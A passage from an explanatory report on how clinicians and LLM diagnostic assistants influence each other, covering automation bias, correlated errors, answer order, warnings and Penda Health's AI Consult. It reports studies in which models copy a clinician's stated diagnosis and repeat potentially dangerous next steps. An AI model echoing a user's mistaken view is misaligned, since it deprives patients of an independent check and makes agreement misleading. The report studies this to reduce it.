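| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 55.7% | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | 78.3% | 67.6 |
| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 36.8% | 47.2 |

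In the first experiment, the labels looked correct partly because participants followed them. At the rates in the table, the average participant gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and about 17 of the others. The drug worked, so about 19 patients in the first group would have recovered, compared with about 14 in the second. Someone who looked only at the recoveries would conclude the AI was right. To discover the mistake, participants had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

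That doesn't explain the second experiment, in which about 21 of 30 patients in each group would have recovered with or without the drug. Participants still rated the useless drug as moderately effective, and as more effective for the patients the AI had labelled as sensitive.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that this might have been reasonable deference. The disease was invented, so participants couldn't use medical knowledge to question the labels, and many probably assumed that somebody had validated the system. Everyone saw labels attributed to AI, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the attribution mattered. The same researchers had found a similar pattern earlier among members of the public, in experiments that did not emphasise AI. The task was also much simpler than diagnosis and involved no LLM. Still, doctors in an emergency department often get weaker feedback than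 these participants did. For example, if the man with the torn aorta dies, doctors may attribute his death to a severe heart attack.

### Correct advice that clinicians don't use

A clinician's error can also persist when the model is right, if the clinician rejects or overlooks the correct advice. This is called under-reliance, and it is easy to miss afterwards because the outcome looks like an ordinary human mistake.

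Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this possibility with the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose cases either with conventional resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, or with those resources plus GPT-4. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

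That last figure probably overstates how much better GPT-4 was at diagnosis. The scoring gave credit for listing plausible conditions, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. An LLM can write all of this in seconds, while the physicians had limited time. The model's score also came from only three runs on the same six cases, and its estimated lead of 16 points over the physicians without GPT-4 was imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 30.

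The model's advantage could have been lost in several ways. A physician might have made an input error by typing in only part of the case, so that GPT-4 never gave the correct answer. Or GPT-4 might have given the correct answer, and the physician skimmed past it or disagreed with it. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompts might have helped, since they had carefully developed the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone. They did not measure how often physicians ignored correct advice.

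*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* states more confidently that physicians "frequently dismiss accurate recommendations in favor of their own initial impressions". That may be true, but Goh and colleagues' scores alone can't confirm it. The evidence is clearer for members of the public. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, they often failed to use the information the models gave them.

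Later trials found that access to a model can help physicians a great deal. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025, all of whom first completed training in AI, including LLMs. Those who could consult an LLM scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

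Both groups received the training, so the trial can't show whether it explains the difference from Goh and colleagues' result, though the paper argues that physicians need AI education. The physicians without an LLM also scored far lower than their American counterparts (42.6% against 74%), which left the model much more room to help.

Physicians in the planted-error trial had wrong advice available on half of their cases and still scored 73.3%, well above the 42.6% scored by physicians with no LLM in the other trial. The comparison is only rough, because the two trials recruited different people and may have used different cases. But it is a reason not to read the 14-point loss as evidence that physicians in the planted-error trial would have been better off without ChatGPT.

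### Why doctor and model together may not beat the model

Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The magazine suggests that one cause is algorithm aversion, which means overriding a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Aversion may explain part of the result, but the radiologists studied by Gaube and colleagues thought less of AI advice and still followed it.

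An invented set of 100 cases shows how selective a clinician has to be about following the model. The clinician and the model are both right in 62 cases, only the clinician is right in 8, only the model is right in 23, and both are wrong in 7. The clinician alone is right in 70 cases and the model alone in 85. If the clinician always follows the model, the joint answer is right in 85. If the clinician follows the model in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, the joint answer is right in 77 or 78.

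To beat the model, the clinician has to tell good advice from bad. Let *a* be the share of the model's correct advice that the clinician accepts when the clinician was wrong, and *k* the share of its wrong advice that the clinician rejects when the clinician was right. The number of correct joint answers is:

62 + 23*a* + 8*k*

A clinician who accepts 80% of the good advice has to reject at least 58% of the bad advice to do better than the model. Measuring overall trust therefore isn't enough. Telling doctors to be more sceptical may raise the share of bad advice they reject (*k*) but lower the share of good advice they accept (*a*), and in this example *k* has to rise almost three times as much as *a* falls to make up for the loss.

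### A copilot that listens to the consultation

A recent simulation can be used to estimate how selectively physicians use a model's advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) asked 13 Spanish family doctors to hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and showed the doctor nothing.

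The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's final three in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first-listed diagnosis was correct in 57.0% with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, which makes the assistant seem more useful than it would be to a doctor with ordinary references. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

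The assistant also ran in consultations where doctors couldn't see its suggestions, so the researchers could check how often doctors would have agreed with its wrong suggestions anyway. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors put a matching diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see it and 19 of 47 (40%) where they couldn't. A study without this comparison might have attributed all 29 matches to automation bias, though many of those doctors would probably have made the same mistake unaided. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study can't establish that the suggestions misled anyone.

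When the model's suggestion was correct, the published counts show that doctors put a matching diagnosis first in 73 of the 89 consultations where they could see it (82%) and in 47 of the 73 where it was hidden (64%). Seeing a suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points when it was correct and by about 16 when it was wrong. These are unadjusted figures from a small sample, but they give no sign that the doctors could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. The doctors benefited because most of the suggestions were correct. In the other 16 consultations where a correct suggestion was visible, the doctor put a different diagnosis first, which suggests that some correct advice went unused.

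The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest quarter of cases (by 44 points) and to do harm on the easiest quarter (by 8), but the true differences are probably smaller. Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how badly the doctors without the assistant did on each case. If those few doctors happened to do badly on a case, it would count as hard, and the assistant would then appear to have helped. The pattern would still make sense if doctors needed no help with easy cases and a wrong suggestion could only distract them.

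### When the advice is the clinician's own error

The wrong advice discussed so far has mostly come from researchers or an image-reading tool rather than from the clinician's own thinking. Through content steering, an LLM can also repeat the clinician's own error. If the model ranks heart attack first because the clinician did, it looks to the clinician as though a second reader has independently reached the same conclusion.

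When a model repeats a clinician's own error, the error may be harder to catch than a planted one because it agrees with what the clinician already thinks. A planted error can contradict the clinician's view and give them a reason to look again. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that anchoring and confirmation bias can lead clinicians to reject correct output and accept incorrect output that fits their existing hypothesis. If so, the clinicians most likely to steer a model towards a wrong diagnosis are also the least likely to question its reply.

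In the planted-error trial, the model's advice could turn a physician's right answer into a wrong one. When the model repeats a clinician's own error, the clinician is already wrong, and the harm is losing the correction the model would have offered if it had seen only the case. The clinician may also become more confident and skip a scan they would otherwise have ordered. A study that counted only changes from right to wrong would miss these harms.

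None of the studies described here observed the whole loop, from a clinician's error to the model's advice and back to the clinician. Lopez and colleagues showed the first half with real clinicians' mistaken answers, though mainly on one case, and those clinicians never read the model's replies. Qazi and colleagues showed that wrong advice makes physicians less accurate, but the researchers chose the errors without regard to what each physician already believed.

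The copilot study comes closer, because the doctor and the assistant could influence each other within one consultation. The assistant heard only what was said, and the doctor chose the questions. A doctor who suspects a heart attack might ask about smoking and family history but never ask whether the pain spreads to the back. The assistant would then suggest a heart attack, which would seem to confirm the doctor's suspicion. This could explain some of the 40% agreement with wrong suggestions that the doctors never saw, since their questions had shaped those suggestions too. But difficult cases could also have led the doctor and the assistant to the same wrong answer independently. The study did not record what the doctors thought before the first suggestion appeared, and even the output used to assess the assistant alone came from the same doctor-led conversations. The study therefore can't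 show whether the assistant would have been right with the full case, or whether its reply caused a doctor to keep a wrong diagnosis.

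## When agreement between clinician and model is weak evidence

When the model agrees that the man is probably having a heart attack, how much more certain the clinician should be depends on how the model reached its answer.

### The second-opinion argument

People who want to give clinicians a model as a second reader often argue that a check can only reduce error. If the model agrees, nothing is lost, and if it disagrees, the clinician gets a chance to catch a mistake. The argument relies on four assumptions:

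1. The model makes its mistakes on different cases from the clinician.
2. The model's answer does not depend on the clinician's.
3. When the two differ, the clinician can tell which of them is right.
4. Having a check does not make the clinician less careful.

A model's answer often depends on the clinician's view when the model has read it. Amoei and colleagues cite a further analysis of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the model reproduced every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. People are also poor at telling good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets, four of them medical, and found that when the AI contradicted people's judgement, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and about 20% where it was wrong. Automation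 bias can also make clinicians less careful, as it seems to have done with the breast-screening readers who had AI prompts.

The assumption that the model errs on different cases has better support, although the evidence is mixed.

### Whether clinicians and models fail on the same cases

Clinicians and models have different weaknesses. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors. An LLM doesn't get tired, but it may invent a fact, or change its answer when the same findings appear in a different order. Both can anchor, though not necessarily in the same cases. But LLMs learn medicine largely from what people have written, so they may pick up the same mental shortcuts that mislead doctors.

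*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians and LLMs on the same 2,133 written cases. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors diagnose a case and then see the answer. Physicians had submitted 40,762 differential diagnoses for these cases. The researchers gave the same text to five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. They then matched the answers to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same diagnosis.

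The LLMs left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed, most often in first place. When both members of a pair were wrong, two LLMs were more likely than a physician and an LLM to have put the same wrong diagnosis first.

But these results suggest that the errors of physicians and LLMs are correlated. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all the cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed. If their errors had been unrelated to the model's, the two rates would have been about the same. The published figures imply that a physician and the model with the fewest misses both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with about 17% if their errors had been independent.

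The study's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded both routine cases and very difficult ones. The five models are also old by late 2026. Newer models miss fewer diagnoses, but physicians might be less able to supply the ones these models still miss. But the physicians in the study read the same text as the models, while a clinician at the bedside has seen the patient, so a clinician's errors could differ more from a model's in practice than they did in the study.

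Berger and colleagues' data also suggest that some cases are hard for both people and AI. They looked at cases where one person working without AI had disagreed with the AI, and checked what a second unaided person decided. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, even though the first person had got the case right.

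*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) studied 729 breast cancers from an Australian screening programme. In every case, two radiologists had reported an earlier mammogram as normal. A panel of experts reviewed those earlier mammograms and judged that the radiologists had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of them. Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the others. The missed cancers were therefore harder for the models too, although the models still detected most of them.

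The 83% detection rate may be too high. The better model also detected about 89% of the cancers that the panel could not see on the earlier images even with hindsight, so it had probably read at least some of the later images, on which the screening programme found the cancer. If it also read the later images of the missed cancers, the 83% overstates how many it would have caught at the time.

### Programs that failed together

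Software engineers in the 1980s had the same hope for independent checks. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer counts as correct. The method relies on the assumption that programs written independently will also fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 versions. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. They rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had set, in a passage quoted by Ganssle, an engineer and blogger. Some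 supporters of multiversion programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

This result could arise without copying. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Eckhardt and Lee, which showed that programs tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. The same reasoning applies to diagnosis. As an invented example, suppose half of all patients are easy to diagnose and half are hard. The clinician and the model each misdiagnose 5% of the easy patients and 45% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each half. Each misdiagnoses 25% of patients overall. If their errors were also independent across all patients, both would be wrong on 6.25% of patients. Both are in fact wrong on 10.25%, the average of 0.05² and 0.45².

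People working separately also make some of the same mistakes. If three independent readers are each right 67.8% of the time, their majority vote should be right 75.6% of the time. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, unaided readers with that average accuracy reached only 70.5% by majority vote. Readers' remaining errors were more varied when they had AI assistance during the task, so using AI doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike.

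### How much agreement is worth

An invented example shows how much copying weakens agreement as evidence. Suppose the clinician alone is right 75% of the time and the model alone 85%. When both are wrong, they name the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, and their errors are otherwise independent. For 1,600 patients, the calculation is as follows:

- The clinician is right about 1,200 patients and wrong about 400.
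- The model is right about 85% of the 1,200, so both are right about 1,020.
- The model is wrong about 15% of the 400, so both are wrong about 60. They name the same wrong diagnosis for 30% of those, which is 18.
- They agree on 1,020 + 18 = 1,038 patients, and the shared diagnosis is right for 1,020 ÷ 1,038, or 98%.

Agreement between independent readers is therefore strong evidence, even though neither is especially accurate alone.

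Now suppose the model repeats the clinician's diagnosis for a random half of the patients. For the 800 patients it assesses independently, the two agree on the right diagnosis for 510 and on the same wrong one for 9. For the other 800 they always agree, and they are right for 600 and wrong for 200. In total they agree on 1,319 patients and are right for 1,110 of them, or 84%. If the model always repeats the clinician, they agree on all 1,600 and are right for 1,200, or 75%, which is how often the clinician would be right without the model.

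| How often the model repeats the clinician | Agreed and right | Agreed and wrong | Chance that an agreed diagnosis is right | Clinician's errors the model disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,020 | 18 | 98% | 382 |
| Half the time | 1,110 | 209 | 84% | 191 |
| Always | 1,200 | 400 | 75% | 0 |

As the model copies the clinician more, it agrees more often, but its agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct. The last column shows that it also disagrees with fewer of the clinician's 400 errors.

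For other numbers, let *c* be the clinician's accuracy, *m* the model's accuracy when it answers independently, *s* the chance that they name the same wrong diagnosis when both are wrong, and *r* the share of cases in which the model repeats the clinician. The chance that an agreed diagnosis is right is:

*c*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*m*] ÷ [*r* + (1 − *r*)(*cm* + *s*(1 − *c*)(1 − *m*))]

The top of the fraction is the chance that the clinician and model agree and are right, and the bottom is the chance that they agree at all. If the model copies the clinician's diagnosis in just one case in ten, the share of agreed diagnoses that are wrong rises from 1.7% to 5.1%.

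Hard cases alone weaken the evidence from agreement less than copying does in this example. Suppose the model never copies, but it and the clinician are both wrong about 120 patients instead of 60, which is more overlap than Zöller and colleagues' figures imply. Both are then right about 1,080 patients and name the same wrong diagnosis for 36, so an agreed diagnosis is still right 97% of the time. Hard cases may also lead both to the same mistake more often. If that happens for 80% of those 120 patients, an agreed diagnosis is right only 92% of the time. The man with the torn aorta could be one of those patients, because a heart attack is the obvious wrong answer.

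Real models don't copy at random. A clinician who reads "most likely a heart attack" can't tell whether the model copied their diagnosis or would have reached it without them, but they do know whether they gave the model their opinion first.

### Why an average gain can hide lost independence

People usually do better with AI than without it, but this doesn't necessarily mean that lost independence is a minor problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in many fields. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between studies with different scoring systems. Researchers conventionally call an effect of this size medium.

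In the experiments that also measured how well the AI did alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an earlier review by the same researchers that covered mostly older kinds of AI, found a similar shortfall of 0.23. In that review, combining people and AI brought gains when people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better.

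In the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Only 54 experiments contributed to the comparison with the better member, and their results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. The direction of the result is fairly secure, though, because removing the outlying experiments only reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

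There is much less evidence specific to medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. Only two could be combined to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy, and the result was too imprecise to be useful. Two others, which scored diagnosis and management together, showed an average gain of 4.9 percentage points with an LLM, but the expected range in a new setting was from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that made the comparison, clinicians with an LLM did not consistently do better than the LLM alone.

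Individual trials show the same pattern. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of difficult kidney cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. The clinicians without AI had no other reference sources, which probably made the gain larger than it would be in practice. The paper also gives results from Everett and colleagues' trial, in which clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the clinician or the AI answered first, while the AI alone scored 90%.

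None of these comparisons shows that copying caused the shortfall. Clinicians might have rejected correct advice, for example. But the results do show that clinicians using a model can outperform unaided clinicians and still fall well short of the model alone.

The 1,600 invented patients show how copying could cause such a loss. Suppose the clinician always adopts the model's answer. A model that never copies would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 1,200 to 1,360. A model that repeats the clinician's diagnosis half the time would raise it only to 1,280, because it is right about 85% of the patients it assesses independently and 75% of the rest. A trial that compared clinicians with and without this second model would show a gain of five percentage points, which might look like a success. But it could not show that copying had halved the possible gain and made agreement much weaker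 evidence.

Clinicians can benefit more from AI on average when their judgement is less independent of it. The review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues, which Medical Economics cited, reports that clinicians benefited more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first (abstract reproduced in Fitton, 2025). This could be because clinicians anchor on their own first diagnosis. Those who defer from the start to an AI that is usually right avoid that, but they are also less likely to catch its errors.

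According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue in *JAMA* that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than the two together. They expect that a human in the loop will probably make the AI's performance worse. The averages from Vaccaro and colleagues are consistent with this, at least for people who receive the AI's advice and then decide.

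But the result isn't inevitable. When Zöller and colleagues combined one physician's list of diagnoses with one LLM's, the combined list was more accurate than either alone, although most of the LLMs were better than the average physician. Their formula gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources. The physicians and the models had produced their lists separately, so neither list could influence the other, and no clinician had to choose between their own diagnosis and the model's.

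## Ways to keep a clinician's error from spreading

A clinician who wants an independent opinion can ask for the model's answer before giving their own. In the emergency department, the clinician would enter the man's tearing pain and the blood pressure in both arms, read the model's list of possible diagnoses, and only then mention that they suspect a heart attack.

### Who answers first

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians in December 2024 and January 2025. Nearly all worked in internal medicine, and 39 were still in specialist training. They used a version of GPT-4 customised with written instructions. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues used in their trial of ordinary GPT-4.

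In the model-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and saw the model's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other 43 physicians first answered the case using conventional resources. They then pasted in the case and their answer, read the model's reply and decided whether to revise. In both groups, the model could also draw up a table comparing the two opinions, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

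Physicians scored an average of 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for conventional resources alone. The 75% comes from the first answers of the clinician-first group, which complicates both comparisons. Graders who didn't know the source of an answer marked it on the 19-point scale from Goh and colleagues' trial, which gave credit for reasoning and next steps as well as diagnosis, so the scores are not rates of correct diagnosis.

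The two orders differed by 3.0 points overall, in favour of model-first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The model-first group did better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts of the answer that most affect a patient.

Reading the model's second opinion sometimes made physicians' answers worse. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). In 11 of those 12 cases, the score fell by one point out of four. The trial can't show how often the model misled physicians who saw its answer first, because they didn't write down their own answers beforehand.

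The paper gives three figures for the model alone: 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. All are higher than the scores of physicians who had the model's help, though the difference was not statistically significant. The figures are also rough because they come from 30 answers. The model had listed seven next steps without ranking them, and the graders counted only the first three.

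The order affected the model's independence much more. In the sample of 58 cases mentioned earlier, the model's supposedly independent analysis contained all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had already read them and 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

Everett and colleagues ran this check only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and their sample covered just two of the six cases. But Lopez and colleagues found the same thing when they gave GPT-4o real physicians' answers to all six. Excluding physicians' answers that missed the diagnosis, the model and the physician shared at least three diagnoses in 8.3% of runs when the model had not read the physician's list, and in 79.4% when it had.

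The clinician-first group did nearly as well overall even though the model copied so much from the physicians' first answers. One likely reason is that those answers were mostly good.

Both orders also produced better results than the trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and found that ordinary GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the structured way of working, and point out that unaided physicians scored similarly in the two trials, as did the model alone. However, their physicians were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

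### Committing separately

If the model answers first, the clinician can't steer it but may anchor on its list. A clinician who answers first has their own diagnosis to compare with the model's, but the model may repeat that diagnosis back to them. Everett and colleagues suspect that the model's advice is more persuasive when it comes first, which could explain why the model-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model was stronger than the average physician on these cases, so anchoring on its answer usually helped, but it would hurt on a case that the model got wrong.

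A third arrangement avoids both problems by having the clinician and the model answer separately. The clinician writes down a diagnosis and plan where the model can't read them, the model receives only the case, and then the software shows both answers. For the man with chest pain, the clinician would have written "heart attack, blood thinners" and the model might have written "aortic dissection, scan first", so the disagreement would have been on the screen before anyone gave the drug. If both had written "heart attack", their agreement would have been stronger evidence than agreement from a model that had read the clinician's view.

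Everett and colleagues intended their clinician-first arrangement to work much like this, but the prompt included the clinician's answer, and they relied on an instruction to keep the model independent of it. Leaving the answer out is far more dependable. Some physicians did this by accident when they broke the trial's rules and pasted in the case without their own answer.

The main drawback is the extra time it takes the clinician, since the model can work while the clinician writes. As a rough guide, physicians in the trial who answered first and followed the instructions took an average of 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the model-first group. An extra minute and a half is a lot for a doctor with a full waiting room, but it is a short delay before giving a drug that could kill the patient. A hospital could therefore ask for separate answers only before risky tests and treatments,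 which is also when the National Academies committee thinks checking the diagnosis matters most.

Writing down a diagnosis may also make a clinician more attached to it, which could be why clinicians in the review by Liu and colleagues benefited less from AI when they judged first. If the clinician and the AI each commit to a diagnosis separately, the clinician can see when they disagree but still has to judge which diagnosis is right.

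The two answers also have to be combined at some point, and Lopez and colleagues warn that the model can anchor on the clinician's view when this happens. If the model writes the combined plan, it may drop dissection. The software should therefore show the model's original answer, unchanged, next to any combined version.

Changing the order in which the clinician and the model give their opinions doesn't correct an error in the input. If the clinician leaves the arm pressures out of the case description, the model can't take them into account, even if it answers separately.

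### Warning the model about the clinician

Sometimes a clinician has to reveal their opinion, for example to ask whether a particular plan is safe. Lopez and colleagues tested whether a warning could stop a model from copying that opinion. One version added a statement to the clinician's input, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning". Another changed the model's standing instructions to say that the user was an inexperienced clinician, prone to omissions and errors. A third did both. They tested all three on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with low reasoning, using the same 61 journal cases as before.

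The warnings worked well for keeping the correct diagnosis on the list. Without them, misleading context lowered the share of runs that included it by 10.4 percentage points for GPT-5, 3.2 for Sonnet and 2.9 for Gemini. All three versions of the warning eliminated the loss for GPT-5 and Gemini, and the inexperienced-user instruction did so for Sonnet. When the clinician's input expressed uncertainty, Sonnet did slightly better with misleading context (73.0%) than with the case alone (70.5%). Perhaps the warning made it search more for diagnoses the clinician had missed.

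Warning a model that the clinician may be wrong could also make it discount good advice, but models given expert context included the correct diagnosis about as often with the warning as without it. This result is only partly reassuring, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. The experiment didn't test whether a warned model would still accept a correct argument later in the conversation.

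The warnings had less effect on how the models ranked the diagnoses. Sonnet ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.9% of runs with misleading context, and this rose to 43.0% when the clinician expressed uncertainty. GPT-5 and Gemini improved little or not at all. For the man with the torn aorta, a warning might keep dissection on the list without moving it above heart attack.

The results for dangerous next steps depended on how severe the harm would be. The table shows results averaged over the three models and, in the "with warning" columns, also over the three versions of the warning.

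| Harm rating | Repeated at least once in 20 runs, no warning | With warning | Repeated in more than half of runs, no warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The warnings greatly reduced the copying of steps that could do mild or moderate harm, but they had the least effect on potentially fatal steps. The bottom row covers only 27 of these, so 3.7% is an average of one step per model, and the fall to 2.9% could easily be chance.

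GPT-5 accounts for much of the failure. Without a warning, it repeated 11 of the 27 potentially fatal steps (40.7%) at least once. With a warning, it repeated 10 to 14 of them (37.0% to 51.9%), depending on the version of the warning, so it copied more with one version than with no warning. Sonnet responded much better. It repeated at most 18% of the steps in any harm category under any of the warnings, and it never repeated a potentially fatal step in more than half of its runs.

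Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should prompt clinicians to flag their uncertainty and pass this on to the model. But a clinician who has anchored on a heart attack probably doesn't feel uncertain, so the flag would be missing in the cases that need it most. Software could instead add a statement of uncertainty to every request, whether or not the clinician agrees with it. The results with expert context suggest that this would do little harm when the clinician is right.

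### Asking the model many times

A hospital can also run the same request many times and keep only the next steps that recur. From their 20 runs per case, Lopez and colleagues discarded any next step that appeared in half of the runs or fewer. The share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and in 10 of the 21 variants none remained. The filter kept an average of 73.1% of the helpful steps that experts had proposed and removed 20.5%.

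The fall from 32.1% to 5.3% overstates the benefit to a clinician who would otherwise ask once, because the higher figure covers all 20 replies. The published figures put limits on what a single reply would contain:

- The models repeated 26.8% of the potentially fatal steps in 1 to 10 of the 20 runs. Each of these steps has a 5% to 50% chance of appearing in a single reply.
- They repeated another 5.3% in 11 to 20 runs. Each of these has a 55% to 100% chance.
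- At the lowest, a single reply would contain 26.8% × 0.05 + 5.3% × 0.55 = 4.3% of the potentially fatal steps.
- At the highest, it would contain 26.8% × 0.5 + 5.3% × 1 = 18.7%.

After filtering, the figure is 5.3%. Compared with asking once, the filter might therefore remove most of the danger or none of it.

Filtering can remove suggestions that a model copies occasionally, but not those it copies nearly every time, which is why GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still repeated about 30% of the potentially fatal steps after filtering. Filtering also requires the hospital to pay for 20 replies to each question.

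The 73.1% figure for helpful steps is probably too high when the clinician is wrong. In that test, the expert had already written the helpful steps into the prompt, so the model only had to repeat them. The clinician who suspects a heart attack hasn't mentioned a scan of the aorta, and if the model suggests one in only eight of 20 runs, the filter deletes it.

Another option is to give the model more time to reason. This made GPT-5 harder to mislead, but the versions that reasoned also accepted fewer correct arguments.

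### Warning the clinician about the model

In their second trial, posted as a preprint in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tried to make physicians more selective about the advice they accept. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each case. The researchers produced the ratings by averaging those of three LLMs from different model families.

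Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). By comparison, flawed advice lowered scores by 14.0 points in an earlier trial. The cues therefore seem worthwhile, though their true benefit could be very small. Physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so the trial can't show which helped.

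A rating for each case gives physicians a reason to doubt one recommendation and accept the next, which general advice to be sceptical can't do. This works only if the rating models detect the error. Zöller and colleagues found that LLMs tend to make the same mistakes, so the rating models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones.

Ratings like these could also expose advice that a model had copied from the clinician, provided the rating models were not shown the clinician's opinion. The trial didn't test this, because the researchers chose the errors themselves.

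### A model that reviews the clinician's notes

All of these experiments used written cases. The best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not doctors but have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o checks the officer's notes for mistakes during the visit.

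The tool runs whenever the officer finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the history, test orders, diagnosis or medications. It shows a green tick if it finds no concern, a yellow bell that the officer can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer makes the final decision. An earlier version ran only when officers clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice.

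*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had in effect randomly chosen which officers in each clinic received it. Without knowing about the tool, 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%.

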